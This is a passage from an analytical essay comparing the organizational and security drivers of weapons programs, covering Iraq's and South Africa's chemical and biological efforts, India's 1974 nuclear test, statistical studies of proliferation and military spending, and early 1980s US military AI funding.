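As with Biopreparat, secrecy limited any deterrent effect, although Iraq's chemical attacks had given Israel and Iran reason to expect the worst.

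Saddam also valued chemical weapons for suppressing opposition, and he used them against Iraqi Kurds, most notoriously at Halabja in March 1988. Smithson adds that owning unconventional weapons confirmed Saddam's belief that he was a great Arab leader. Weapons can support a dictator's opinion of himself even when they are secret, though Cross and Carus reject prestige as a motive for secret germ weapons.

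### Hussein Kamel's empire

A scientist's proposal revived the work. According to Smithson, Iraqi researchers seeking money and party advancement pitched pet projects to officials who may not have understood the science. In the early 1980s Nassir al-Hindawi, a professor in Baghdad, proposed developing two germ weapons. The president's office sent his proposal to Al Muthanna, the country's main chemical weapons plant. Rihab Taha, a microbiologist who had recently earned a doctorate in Britain, took over the research there in 1984. The plant's director reportedly told her that he "did not want research to put on a shelf."

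The program soon came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's cousin and son-in-law. He became head of the Special Security Organization in 1983 and of the Military Industrialization Commission in 1987. That year Taha's group began reporting to a research center under the security organization, so Kamel controlled both the agency that housed the program and the industries that supplied it. He chose which weapons to make, and in 1990 he ordered a veterinary vaccine plant to switch to weapons work.

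The Defense Ministry seems to have been merely the customer. The officers who would have used the weapons had little say in their design, and nobody outside Kamel's organizations was in a good position to reject a bad idea. Iraq accepted one scientist's plan for a poison that can take decades to cause its main disease, and that decision bewildered United Nations inspectors.

In 1990 Kamel ordered a crash program. Workers filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads just before the January 15, 1991, deadline for Iraq to withdraw from Kuwait. Smithson thinks these weapons would probably have worked badly, and an Iraqi missile commander regarded them as weapons of terror without military value. The approaching war explains the rush, but Kamel's unchecked control does more to explain why seven years of work produced so little.

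### The deadline nobody mentioned to Saddam

Iraq's nuclear program is a well-documented example of officials hiding failure from a leader. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), describing a page of her book *Unclear Physics*, recounts an April 1987 meeting of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. Two years earlier, the program's leaders had promised Saddam a major breakthrough. At the meeting, its scientific head, Jafar, told his colleagues they would miss the deadline. They had put most of their resources into one method of enriching uranium, which still gave unreliable results, and had neglected the alternatives.

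The first commissioner to speak asked whether they would report this to Saddam. After hours of discussion, they decided not to tell him. Senior participants later called the meeting the most stressful of the program.

Braut-Hegghammer argues that dictators who concentrate power in their own hands weaken the institutions they need to check what scientists tell them. Saddam and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi both knew of this problem and placed extra controls on their scientists, with mixed results. In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's. Libya never came close to a bomb, but Iraq was dangerously close to a breakthrough when the Gulf War ended its program in 1991.

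She has also argued that Iraq might have succeeded in the 1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, according to a seminar summary by VCDNP (2017), a nonproliferation center in Vienna. In her view, neither leader made the bomb his top priority, which is hard to explain if fear of enemies alone drove their programs.

Iraq's program complicates the capacity explanation. Iraq had oil money and trained scientists, and it could buy equipment abroad, but its administration could not tell whether the money was producing anything. An analyst who measured only wealth and industry would have overestimated Iraq's ability to build a bomb.

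Iraqi scientists exaggerated their own achievements, mostly out of fear, whereas Soviet officials exaggerated what the enemy was doing. In both countries, the program kept its funding because the leader did not know enough to question it.

### Hiding weapons that no longer existed

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the United Nations sent inspectors, known as UNSCOM, to find and eliminate its unconventional weapons. Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy the germ weapons before the inspectors arrived, and the order passed down to Taha. But he tried to keep the means to restart the program, and in April 1991 he allowed the main production plant, Al Hakam, to be presented as a civilian factory. That summer Taha made her scientists sign a document accepting execution if they revealed what they had done.

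Some inspectors suspected from their first visit that Iraq was lying. They eventually found enough evidence to force Iraq to admit in 1995 that it had produced germ agents. Kamel fled to Jordan that August with some of the program's secrets, and his subordinates scrambled to blame someone else for his defection. When he returned the following February, the regime executed him. Smithson credits the inspections and the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996 with effectively ending the program.

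Iraq destroyed the weapons in secret, so it struggled to prove that they were gone. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains why Iraq's leaders did not confess everything. Further admissions made other countries less likely to lift economic sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Leaders also had trouble getting subordinates to follow orders and report honestly. Many of the remaining gaps in Iraq's declarations were accounting problems left over from 1991.

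American officials took Iraq's evasions as signs of hidden weapons. After the United States invaded in 2003, it quickly became evident that there were none, as Helfont (2023) recounts in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*. Saddam had still hoped to rebuild some of his unconventional weapons once sanctions ended, chiefly because of Iran, so the security motive had outlasted the weapons organization.

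### Project Coast's threat briefing

South Africa's white minority government started a chemical and biological program, code-named Project Coast, in 1981, six years after ratifying the treaty against germ weapons. *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981* (Gould, 2005) traces the program to a meeting between the defense minister, Magnus Malan, and his senior officers. They feared that Cuban troops in Angola, where South Africa was fighting, would use chemical weapons.

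The evidence was weak. South African soldiers had captured vehicles with air filters and medical bags containing nerve gas antidotes, but Soviet-made vehicles routinely carried such filters. They also captured what they took for a decontamination truck. Helmoed Heitman, a soldier who examined it, realized it was for embalming bodies, but his finding apparently never reached the senior officers.

The military sent Wouter Basson, a young army doctor, abroad to study other countries' programs. On his return he told the generals that foreign governments ran offensive research through civilian front companies. Gould says this was untrue of the American, British and Russian programs. Basson was closer to the truth than she allows, at least about Russia, since Biopreparat was such a front.

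South Africa adopted the model. Delta G Scientific handled chemical work, and Roodeplaat Research Laboratories handled biological work. Basson and the surgeon general, the military's chief doctor, had first approached Armscor, the state arms company. Its managers reportedly said they were too busy and the work was too sensitive. Another reason, a senior Armscor official told Gould's inquiry, was that the company did not want a program it could not fully control or take full credit for.

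### Basson and the brown envelopes

A committee of senior officers supervised Project Coast, but it usually met only once a year and knew few details. Basson was its secretary and kept its documents. Several of the bodies beneath it seem to have existed mainly on paper. Scientists who supposedly took part in a technical working group later testified that they had never heard of it, and a head of military intelligence said he had never attended a meeting of the security committee he belonged to.

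Daniel Knobel, who became surgeon general in 1988 and was officially the project's manager, said he depended on Basson for everything he knew about it. "His word was accepted," Knobel told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated crimes of the apartheid years.

Financial control was no better. An intelligence officer, Hercules Orffer, testified that Basson would phone from his car, hand over an envelope of payment instructions outside the Pretoria headquarters and drive off. Orffer said Basson's signature was enough to send millions abroad. Basson denied having this authority and said Knobel approved the payments.

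The auditors mostly checked that the paperwork was in order and did not inspect the laboratories' scientific stocks. When the military's inspector general requested an independent audit, Basson advised against it on security grounds. In 1992 the military's finance chief asked to see the project's contracts and was told that they were in a safe somewhere, or that the only person with access was out of the country.

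Gould doubts that Basson could have escaped so many controls on his own. She thinks his superiors wanted to be able to deny knowledge of what he was doing. If so, Krasner's point about inattentive leaders needs amending, because these leaders deliberately kept themselves uninformed. Their ignorance gave Basson his freedom, but they were no less responsible for how he used it.

An earlier reform had also made this easier. Gould and Folb (2002), in *Project Coast*, note that until 1973 a civilian defense secretary had to approve the military's purchases. The government then replaced that official with a military officer who ranked below the chief of the armed forces. Gould and Folb think it would have been hard to launch such a project before the change.

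The state later prosecuted Basson on charges that included fraud, drug dealing and conspiracy to murder. In April 2002, after hearing 153 witnesses, a judge acquitted him of all charges. The judge accepted that the military had left purchasing to Basson and had not wanted to know the details. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's report, as published by SABC News, left open whether directors of companies linked to the project had committed fraud with state money.

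### Enemies at home

The delay in protecting troops suggests that a chemical attack in Angola was not the generals' main fear. Project Coast did not concentrate on protective clothing until after 1986, and defensive training began only in 1988. A soldier who served in Angola in 1987 said his unit's instructions for a chemical attack were to dig foxholes and hide under ponchos.

Gould and Folb conclude that the program's main purpose was to deal with political opposition inside South Africa. In June 1976 police shot schoolchildren protesting in Soweto, and the international outcry led officials to look for other ways of controlling crowds. P. W. Botha, prime minister from 1978, believed that the country faced a "total onslaught" directed from Moscow. That belief made it easy to treat black South Africans demanding the vote as part of a foreign attack.

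Delta G made tear gas by the ton. Roodeplaat developed poisons for assassinating the government's opponents, and members of the police and special forces received some of them. Delta G also produced about a ton each of two street drugs, for reasons nobody has established.

Neither deterrence nor bureaucratic momentum fully explains Project Coast. Deterrence concerns foreign threats, but the people the program targeted were mostly South Africans. These opponents really did threaten white rule, though not the security of the country's people, so the government had not invented a threat to keep a laboratory in business. Cross and Carus treat internal threats to a regime as a separate motive, and the South African case supports doing so.

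Botha's successor, F. W. de Klerk, legalized the African National Congress (ANC) in 1990 and in March 1991 ordered the project to make no lethal chemical agents. The military privatized the front companies that year, and a few insiders profited. The military ended the project in 1993 and formally closed it in January 1995, after the ANC had won the first democratic election.

Gould attributes the end of South Africa's program to the reduced threat, the new leadership, the coming transfer of power and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the country signed in 1993 and which provides for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, had mainly encouraged the military to hide the work more carefully. American and British officials pressed South Africa to close the program only when majority rule was near. By Knobel's account, they worried that the ANC would inherit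 it.

### The five questions for Iraq and South Africa

| Question | Iraq's germ program | Project Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Saddam wanted an answer to Israel and Iran, and a professor proposed specific weapons | Generals worried about Angola, and Basson designed the program |
| Did a plan for use come first? | Apparently not; Saddam named targets in January 1991 | No; Basson presented a policy on chemical weapons in 1990, and no written one on germ weapons has surfaced |
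| Did effort follow the threat? | Mostly; it grew during the war with Iran and again before the Gulf War | Poorly; activity rose between 1989 and 1991 as a political settlement approached |
| Was there independent review? | None that historians know of | None that worked |
| What ended it? | Military defeat and foreign inspectors | New leaders, the end of white rule and a treaty with inspections |

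Saddam's plan came late, but it was his own. He chose Israeli and Saudi cities as targets, overruled Kamel about how to attack them, and wanted the orders written and sealed in case something happened to him. He controlled germ weapons far more directly than Brezhnev or Botha is known to have done.

South Africa's biological work was the harder of the two to justify on security grounds. In about 1977, J. P. de Villiers, a government chemist, wrote in a military manual that germ warfare posed no threat to the country. Gould found no direct germ threat behind the decision four years later. The rise in activity after 1989 looks like bureaucratic momentum, although some officers may have felt more threatened by a negotiated end to apartheid than by the war in Angola.

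### Programs missing from the record

Both programs are known in detail because things went badly wrong for the people running them. Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors. In South Africa, police arrested Basson in 1997 on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy, and investigators then found trunks of project documents at an associate's home. By then the government he had served was gone, and its successor was willing to hold public hearings. A stable government that quietly closed a failed program would have left historians much less evidence.

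The known programs may therefore not be typical of all programs. Paxton (2024), in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites a 2017 study by Carus of the 44 countries suspected of pursuing germ weapons since 1915. Carus judged that 23 had or probably had a program, 3 had only considered one, and 18 had probably never had one. About four in ten suspicions were probably wrong. Nobody can calculate how many programs went unsuspected. Western governments seem to have had no idea how large Japan's wartime program was.

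The gaps probably distort the comparison between explanations. Only three countries are listed as having considered a program without starting one, which seems too few. A leader who rejects a scientist's proposal because he thinks the weapon is useless may leave behind only a memo in a closed archive. Such refusals would be evidence that leaders weigh security benefits, and without them advisers look more persuasive than they were. The known cases probably also exaggerate how often programs end in defeat or a change of regime, since those events open archives.

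The known cases may also understate the role of organizational drivers. An organization that successfully hid its work from its own leader, as the SS tried to do, would be the strongest evidence for such drivers and the least likely to be discovered. These cases can therefore show how an adviser wins approval for a program, but not how often advisers fail. Nuclear programs are easier to count because tests are visible and, as Cross and Carus point out, many of the programs are on the public record.

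## India's 1974 nuclear test and what statistical studies can predict

On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, had tested its own bomb in 1964. Deterrence logic can explain why India wanted to respond to China, but it does not easily explain why the test came ten years later. Sagan bases his case for domestic causes on that delay.

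Political scientists have counted and compared nuclear programs more than any other kind of weapons program. Their work is relevant to whether knowing about lobbies and leaders would have helped anyone predict India's test, a question that India's history alone can't settle.

### Ten years between two tests

Sagan argues that if China's bomb had convinced Indian leaders that they needed a deterrent, they would have started a crash program or looked for a nuclear protector. He finds no evidence of a crash program. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1963 that India could test within four or five years, so technical difficulty doesn't explain its absence. Indian officials said that a guarantee of protection from a single power would conflict with India's policy of non-alignment. They refused to consider foreign bases and publicly doubted that any guarantee would be credible.

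A long argument inside the Indian government followed the Chinese test. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for a bomb. He said India could have one in 18 months, and an arsenal of 50 for less than $21 million. His cost estimate left out the reactors, the separation plants and the cost of taking scientists away from development projects. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri had estimates of $42 million to $84 million, which he considered excessive, and he rebuked legislators who quoted Bhabha's numbers. But Bhabha had supporters in Shastri's Congress party, and Shastri compromised by approving a secret project that would allow India to set off a "peaceful" explosion within six months of a political decision.

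Both men died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives, whatever they were called, and ordered a halt to the preparations. The agency that had pushed for the bomb under Bhabha now blocked it. Krasner's observation that officials don't reliably argue for their own departments holds here, and it rules out a crude version of the organizational explanation, in which the people who run a laboratory always want to build more.

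After Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who favored a bomb began lobbying Prime Minister Indira Gandhi. They allied with the defense laboratories, whose help they needed to make the device. India's civilian nuclear power program had run over budget and had safety problems, and it may have joined the bomb lobby to justify its funding, according to the domestic politics account.

### Gandhi's decision

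Gandhi decided on the test with advice from a few personal advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed services how a nuclear weapon would affect their war plans. The defense minister reportedly heard about the final decision ten days before the test, and the foreign minister got 48 hours' notice. K. B. Lall, a former defense secretary, later argued that security could not have been the reason for the test, since a defense project would have involved some discussion. The government had no systematic weapons program ready to follow the test and was unprepared when Canada immediately ended its nuclear assistance.

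Gandhi needed a success because a long recession, riots in several regions and a split in the Congress party had brought support for her government to a record low by early 1974. She was also in the middle of breaking a railroad strike. In a June poll, 91 percent of literate adults knew about the explosion, and 90 percent of those said they were proud of it. Her own support rose by a third in the month after the test.

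The polls show that the test was popular, but not that Gandhi ordered it to gain support. The polling institute attributed part of her popularity to her handling of the strike. She denied that domestic politics had influenced her, though she conceded that the test "would have been useful for elections." Even the scientists who pushed for the test say they can't know her reasons, because she asked no questions at the decisive meetings and never explained her approval. Sagan accepts that his evidence isn't proof and claims only that it is stronger than any offered for a security motive.

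### The security reading

Realists argue instead that India was bound to follow China, and that the ten years were the time it took to finish the research and development. Afterward India kept enough material and components for a moderate arsenal but deployed no weapons, which realists interpret as a way to deter China without alarming India's other neighbors.

Sagan's best reply is that India went without a bomb for a decade after China tested one, then exploded a device less than three years after it had attacked and broken up Pakistan, its other rival. Its regional position had seldom been stronger. A defender of the security reading could answer that the 1971 war also brought an American aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal, just as Washington was improving relations with Beijing. Shastri's compromise also looks like a sensible hedge by a poor country that didn't yet know how dangerous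 China would become. But it is hard to see why a leader who wanted to deter China would exclude the soldiers who would have to deliver the weapon.

*Why Do States Build*, an Air University study of the Indian case, combines the two readings. In its model, a state goes nuclear when it faces a security threat and the domestic and normative pressures in favor outweigh those against. The model fits India well. The Chinese threat existed from 1964 on, so it can't explain why India tested in 1974 rather than 1968, but without it Bhabha would have had a much weaker case to lobby with. The model's weakness is that a historian weighing the pressures after the event can always conclude that those on the winning side were stronger.

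South Africa's nuclear program raises a similar problem of timing. President de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the country had needed a deterrent against Soviet expansion, especially after the Cuban buildup in Angola began in 1975. Yet the minister of mines had authorized research on nuclear devices in 1971, and the prime minister approved building a few in 1974. The first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. Sagan concludes that the nuclear and mining industries wanted explosives for their own purposes, and that the military doctrine came later.

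India's test illustrates how organizations can drive a weapons program, but it also shows how hard the outcome is to forecast. Even an analyst who knew everyone involved in 1965 would have had to foresee Bhabha's death, his successor's views, the successor's own death five years later, and the prime minister's political troubles in 1974.

### Counting nuclear programs

Statistical studies cover more cases but leave out this kind of detail. They treat each country in each year as one observation and look for conditions that tend to come before a program. They also draw evidence from countries that never tried to build a bomb, which case studies tend to neglect.

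Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a bomb into three stages, usually called exploration, pursuit and acquisition. They mainly used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country that has not yet reached a stage will reach it in a given year, so the years a country like India spent waiting also count as data. They also used multinomial logit, which compares the odds of several possible outcomes at once. They found that states were more likely to move toward the bomb if they had reached a certain level of economic development, faced external threats, lacked a great power's security guarantee and had few ties to the world economy.

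Jo and Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, sorted possible causes into opportunity (whether a state can build a bomb) and willingness (whether it wants one). They analyzed having a program separately from having weapons. Security concerns and technical capability helped explain which states started programs. Security concerns, economic capacity and domestic politics helped explain which ones ended up with weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig wrote in their introduction to a collection of later studies that the measures from these two projects became the standard ones in the field.

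Both studies therefore support both deterrence logic and the capacity explanation. *Spreading Temptation* examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that the two reinforce each other. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, particularly if they also faced security threats. This conflicts with the argument, covered earlier, that civilian programs tend to make a bomb less likely.

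These conditions don't occur at random across countries, though. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that some countries joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty gladly because they had never wanted nuclear weapons, so their later restraint is little evidence of the treaty's effect. The effects of alliances and reactor sales are hard to measure for the same reason, since great powers choose which countries to protect and suppliers choose which to help.

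### What the data sets leave out

*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan 2009) lists five faults in this research. The most relevant here is that the data omit prestige and bureaucratic power. A regression that includes threats and national income but not bureaucratic power can't show that threats matter more than bureaucracy.

The omission is understandable because nobody publishes an annual measure of a laboratory director's influence over the prime minister, whereas governments and international bodies publish national income every year and scholars keep lists of military disputes. For India, such a measure would have to fall when Sarabhai took over and rise again after he died, even though the organization chart hardly changed.

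It may be possible to do better. A study by Gartzke, Kaplow and Mehta considered bureaucratic politics as one possible explanation for which nuclear forces nine states fielded between 1950 and 2000, according to Kaplow's summary in *Research*. But those states already had nuclear weapons and years of public military history.

Montgomery and Sagan also object that scholars rarely check whether their results hold when the dates assigned to nuclear programs change. India's dates are open to dispute. Its program could begin with Shastri's secret project or with the revival after 1971, and Sarabhai's order could count as ending the program or pausing it. The 1974 explosion might or might not count as acquiring nuclear weapons, since no arsenal followed. Only about ten states have acquired the bomb, so changing one state's date by a few years can change a finding.

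### Predicting cases the model has not seen

A statistical model can fit past cases closely and still predict future ones poorly, because it may have fitted coincidences in the data. The usual safeguard is out-of-sample prediction, in which the researcher estimates the model on some of the cases and then checks how well it predicts the others.

Mark Bell did this for nuclear proliferation in a 2016 article, *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*. Solingen and Malnight describe his three techniques in their 2023 reply, *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*. Bell used extreme bounds analysis, rerunning the models with many combinations of variables to see whether each supposed cause kept its effect. He used cross-validation to test predictions on cases he had held back. He also used random forests, which split the data repeatedly, to look for complicated relationships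 that ordinary regressions miss.

Most of the proposed causes did not robustly explain the existing pattern of proliferation, and they predicted little that an extremely simple model could not. No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation across the three techniques.

Bell cautioned that a factor weakly correlated with proliferation may still be a cause, because it may work through several steps or the data may measure it poorly. Threats are likely to be measured poorly because they affect decisions only through leaders' perceptions. For example, Bhabha and Shastri disagreed about how India should respond to the same Chinese test.

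Solingen and Malnight accept most of this but think experts already knew it. They also deny that careful case studies are less rigorous than statistical ones. They emphasize the political strength of coalitions that want to open the country to the world economy, a cause they say was missing from the 31 variables. Studies often use trade figures as a substitute, which Solingen and Malnight argue is misleading. Park Chung-hee of South Korea chose an outward-looking economic strategy in 1964, when his country still traded very little, so that year's figures would wrongly class him as inward-looking.

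They report that decisions to give up nuclear weapons since the 1970s have correlated strongly with decisions to embrace the global economy. That may well be right, but forecasting with it would require measuring a coalition's strength before the nuclear decision, which is about as hard as measuring a laboratory's influence. The reply offers no out-of-sample test of its own.

The causes of proliferation may also change over time. In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow fitted models to a moving window of years, tested them on other periods, and found that the causes have shifted since 1945. Nuclear technology became easier to get, and the nonproliferation treaty took effect. A model could therefore be right about the 1950s and fail on the 1990s. This would explain some of the poor results Bell found, even if the original explanations were correct.

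### A stronger theory of threat

Simple deterrence logic predicts that states in more danger are more likely to get the bomb. Debs and Monteiro offer a better version, which is now probably the strongest case that security is the main cause of proliferation.

In this theory, a state wants nuclear weapons only if it faces a serious threat and has no reliable ally against that threat. The program takes years, and the enemy can attack before it is finished. A weak state without protection will probably be stopped, or will give up because it expects to be. To succeed, a state needs either enough conventional strength to deter a preventive attack or an ally that shields it while it builds.

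This helps explain why measures of threat predict so poorly which states get the bomb. If danger raises a state's desire for a bomb but also the chance that an enemy will prevent one, the most threatened states won't succeed most often. A regression that adds up the effects of separate causes would average the two tendencies and might find almost no effect of threat. Iraq, whose reactor Israeli jets destroyed in 1981, fits the theory well.

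The theory fits India less well. It can explain why India was able to build a bomb, since India was too large for Pakistan to stop and China would have suffered heavy losses by attacking it. It is less useful for explaining why India waited. Organizational drivers may explain the delay by determining when a state acts on an opportunity that its strength and its enemies have created. The theory's main support also comes from historical cases whose outcomes everyone already knew, so it has not yet passed the kind of test that Bell applied.

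### Why rare events cause false alarms

Nuclear programs would be hard to predict even with a good model, because hardly any country starts one in a given year.

Suppose researchers have 1,000 observations, each covering one country in one year, and a weapons program begins in 10 of them. Their model flags 8 of those 10. It correctly clears 90 percent of the other 990 but wrongly flags the remaining 99.

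| Invented example | Program begins | No program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the country | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Model clears the country | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The model identifies most of the real programs, but only 8 of its 107 warnings are correct, or about 7 percent. Its overall accuracy is 89.9 percent. Always predicting "no program" would be 99 percent accurate but would miss every real program.

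The share of warnings that are right depends heavily on how common programs are among the countries examined. If the researchers applied the same model to 1,000 observations of countries already under suspicion, and programs began in 300 of them, it would correctly flag 240 of those 300 and mistakenly flag 70 of the other 700. About 77 percent of its warnings would be right.

Ninety-nine false alarms are acceptable if a government responds to each warning by having an analyst spend a week reading about the country, but disastrous if it responds with an air strike.

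### How well American intelligence forecast the bomb

Governments ask intelligence analysts for forecasts instead of waiting for statistical studies. Analysts can use secret reports and their knowledge of the people involved, but judging their accuracy takes many forecasts. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large set of 70 percent forecasts can show which is more likely.

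In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) collected nearly 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, written between 1957 and 1966. He counted an assessment as correct if the analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened, or gave it less than even odds and it didn't. Nearly 80 percent were correct.

The analysts' early record was poor. The online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* lets readers compare them with someone who always predicted that a country would hold back.

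| Period | Testable assessments | Predictions of proliferation that were correct | Predictions of restraint that were correct | Analysts' overall accuracy | Accuracy of always predicting restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | 43 | 44% of 32 | 64% of 11 | 49% | 58% |
| 1960–1966 | 156 | 84% of 51 | 88% of 105 | 87% | 64% |

The last two columns are calculated from the counts in the appendix. In the late 1950s, the analysts did worse than someone who said "no" every time. They repeatedly expected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany to seek nuclear weapons. When they expressed complete certainty, they were right in 6 of 14 cases, compared with 29 of 31 by the 1960s.

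Miller attributes the improvement to learning from these failures and, in the appendix, finds other explanations weaker. President Kennedy cared more about proliferation than Eisenhower had, but accuracy had already jumped by 1960, before he took office. Spy satellites arrived at about the right time, but they concentrated on countries such as China and Israel, and most of the improvement concerned American allies. About a fifth of all the analysts' assessments were too vague to score, but that share didn't grow, so vaguer language doesn't explain the improvement either. The gains were largest for countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, which fits the idea that they learned by paying attention.

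Their reasoning about West Germany drew on more than one explanation. In 1960 and 1961 they wrote that doubts about American protection would tempt the Germans toward a bomb, while fear of the Soviet reaction and political obstacles at home would hold them back. They relied too much on treaty restrictions and at first overlooked American opposition. According to the appendix, they were on the whole right for the right reasons.

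The analysts also did well on India, with 15 correct assessments out of 18. This is surprising given the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson's view, quoted in the appendix, that not even the Indian government could have said whether it would join the nuclear club. They did well partly because they normally looked ten years ahead, so someone who predicted in 1966 that India would test would have been right without knowing anything about Sarabhai or the railroad strike.

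A success rate near 80 percent doesn't mean analysts are better than statistical models. They mostly assessed countries that somebody already had reason to worry about, and proliferation occurred in more than a third of their testable cases. That is much closer to the second version of the invented example than to the first.

Expertise does seem to help, however. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but had no advantage at predicting changes in national borders. Nuclear programs take years and need particular people and equipment, which probably gives specialists more evidence to use in their forecasts.

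### Last year's military budget

Military spending is easier to predict statistically because every country has a budget every year. Bureaucratic momentum should also be visible in spending data if each budget starts from the one before.

In *Forecasting military expenditure*, Böhmelt and Bove used data on 141 countries from 1952 to 2000. Their model included each country's military spending in the previous year, the size of its economy, how democratic it was, its rivals' and allies' military spending, and several other measures of its security. They divided 5,684 observations at random into four parts, estimated the model on three, predicted the fourth, and repeated this ten times.

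They scored the results with Theil's U, which compares a model's errors with those of a naive forecast that spending won't change from one year to the next. A score of 1 means the model is no better than the naive forecast, and lower is better. The full model, which used information about economies, governments and enemies as well as past spending, scored 0.97, so its typical error was only about 3 percent smaller than the naive forecast's. Without past spending, the model scored 3.03, so its typical error was about three times as large as the naive forecast's.

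Of the other variables, the size of the economy improved the forecasts most. Leaving it out worsened the score from 0.968 to 0.982, while leaving out rivals' spending worsened it only to 0.969. Böhmelt and Bove conclude that institutions and economics improve forecasts more than the security environment does, although the security environment still matters a little.

A steady budget can have causes other than momentum, so this result may not show that momentum matters most, capacity second and threats much less. A government that responded perfectly to a forty-year rivalry would also spend about the same amount each year, because the threat persists. Spending also stays steady because warships take years to build and soldiers expect their pay and pensions whatever happens abroad.

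Last year's budget also reflects the government's response to earlier threats. In the model, a 10 percent rise in rivals' spending goes with an increase of only about 0.4 percent in a country's own spending in the first year, but about 93 percent of any increase (in logarithms) carries over from each year to the next. If the rivals kept up their higher spending, the total effect would be 0.040 / (1 − 0.929), or about 0.56 percent for every 1 percent. The country would eventually spend between 5 and 6 percent more, though it would take nine or ten years to get halfway there. This estimate is rough because it is very sensitive to the exact rate of carryover, but it shows that a variable that barely improves a one-year forecast can still matter a great deal over a decade.

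The forecasts were also easier than they sound because Böhmelt and Bove divided the observations at random. The model could be trained on a country's spending in 1981 and then tested on its spending in 1980, but a planner in 1980 wouldn't have had the 1981 figure. Past budgets are a good guide to future spending until something important changes. Even when fitted to all the data, the model missed the military build-up around 1954, predicted too high a peak near the end of the Cold War and then predicted too little spending in the late 1990s.

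A better test of momentum would check whether spending continues at those turning points, after a threat has faded. National totals are imprecise even for this, because a government can cut its army and protect a favored laboratory without changing the total. A program as secret as Biopreparat would not have appeared in published figures.

### Who acquired drones

Researchers can study more cases of states acquiring drones than of states acquiring nuclear weapons, though fewer cases than annual budgets provide. Many states have acquired drones in a short time, either by building or buying them. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) collected data on which countries had obtained drones and treated the most capable kinds separately.

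They found that states with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to acquire drones, and that technical capacity also mattered. They argued that democratic and autocratic leaders have different political reasons to want advanced drones. Drones let a democratic leader avoid pilot casualties, for example, while an autocrat can rely on fewer people to carry out an attack.

Demand for drones is easier to connect with a specific threat than demand for nuclear weapons is in most nuclear studies, because a country that patrols a disputed border or hunts insurgents has an obvious use for an aircraft that can watch the ground for hours. The capacity to make drones is likely to matter less as the number of sellers grows, since states can buy them instead.

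The data cover drone acquisition, so an air force run by pilots that buys a few drones and leaves its squadrons, training and promotions unchanged would count the same as one that reorganizes around them. A military service's interests are most likely to show in that difference.

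## Two programs of 1983: American military AI and the Soviet answer to missile defence

In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began one of the first large state programs in military AI, the Strategic Computing Initiative. Over the next ten years DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computer research. In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars," a research program on ways to shoot down Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Soviet design bureaus answered with a long list of projects.

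In both countries, people seeking money for technology cited a foreign rival to justify it. Neither program became entrenched the way Biopreparat did.

### How DARPA used Japan

Strategic Computing was the idea of Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, IPTO. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), he believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances, and that tight budgets in the 1970s had left university laboratories badly underfunded. Roland and Shiman write that he conceived the program as "a source of patronage for his professional family." Allen Newell, an AI pioneer whose university depended on DARPA grants, also saw the office's managers as members of his own community, saying, "The guys who ran IPTO were ourselves."

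In his first proposal, in September 1982, Kahn asked for roughly $650 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the request by citing competition with Japan, whose trade ministry had announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build computers with human intelligence. In the May 1983 draft, the stated rival was the Soviet Union, although the research still covered the same three fields. The stated rival was Japan again when DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, took the plan to Congress.

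Cooper had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind the Americans and heading down the wrong path. He later said he had made the trip specifically to collect material for his argument. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he admitted. Threat inflation is usually hard to establish because proving it requires knowing what officials privately believed, but Cooper disclosed his own view.

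Congress was easy to persuade. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher with DARPA funding, had published a book warning that Japan was about to take over the field. In April 1983 a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and should spend substantially more than the $50 million he wanted for the first year. Some of Cooper's allies were sincerely worried too, including his boss at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer.

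### A project for each service

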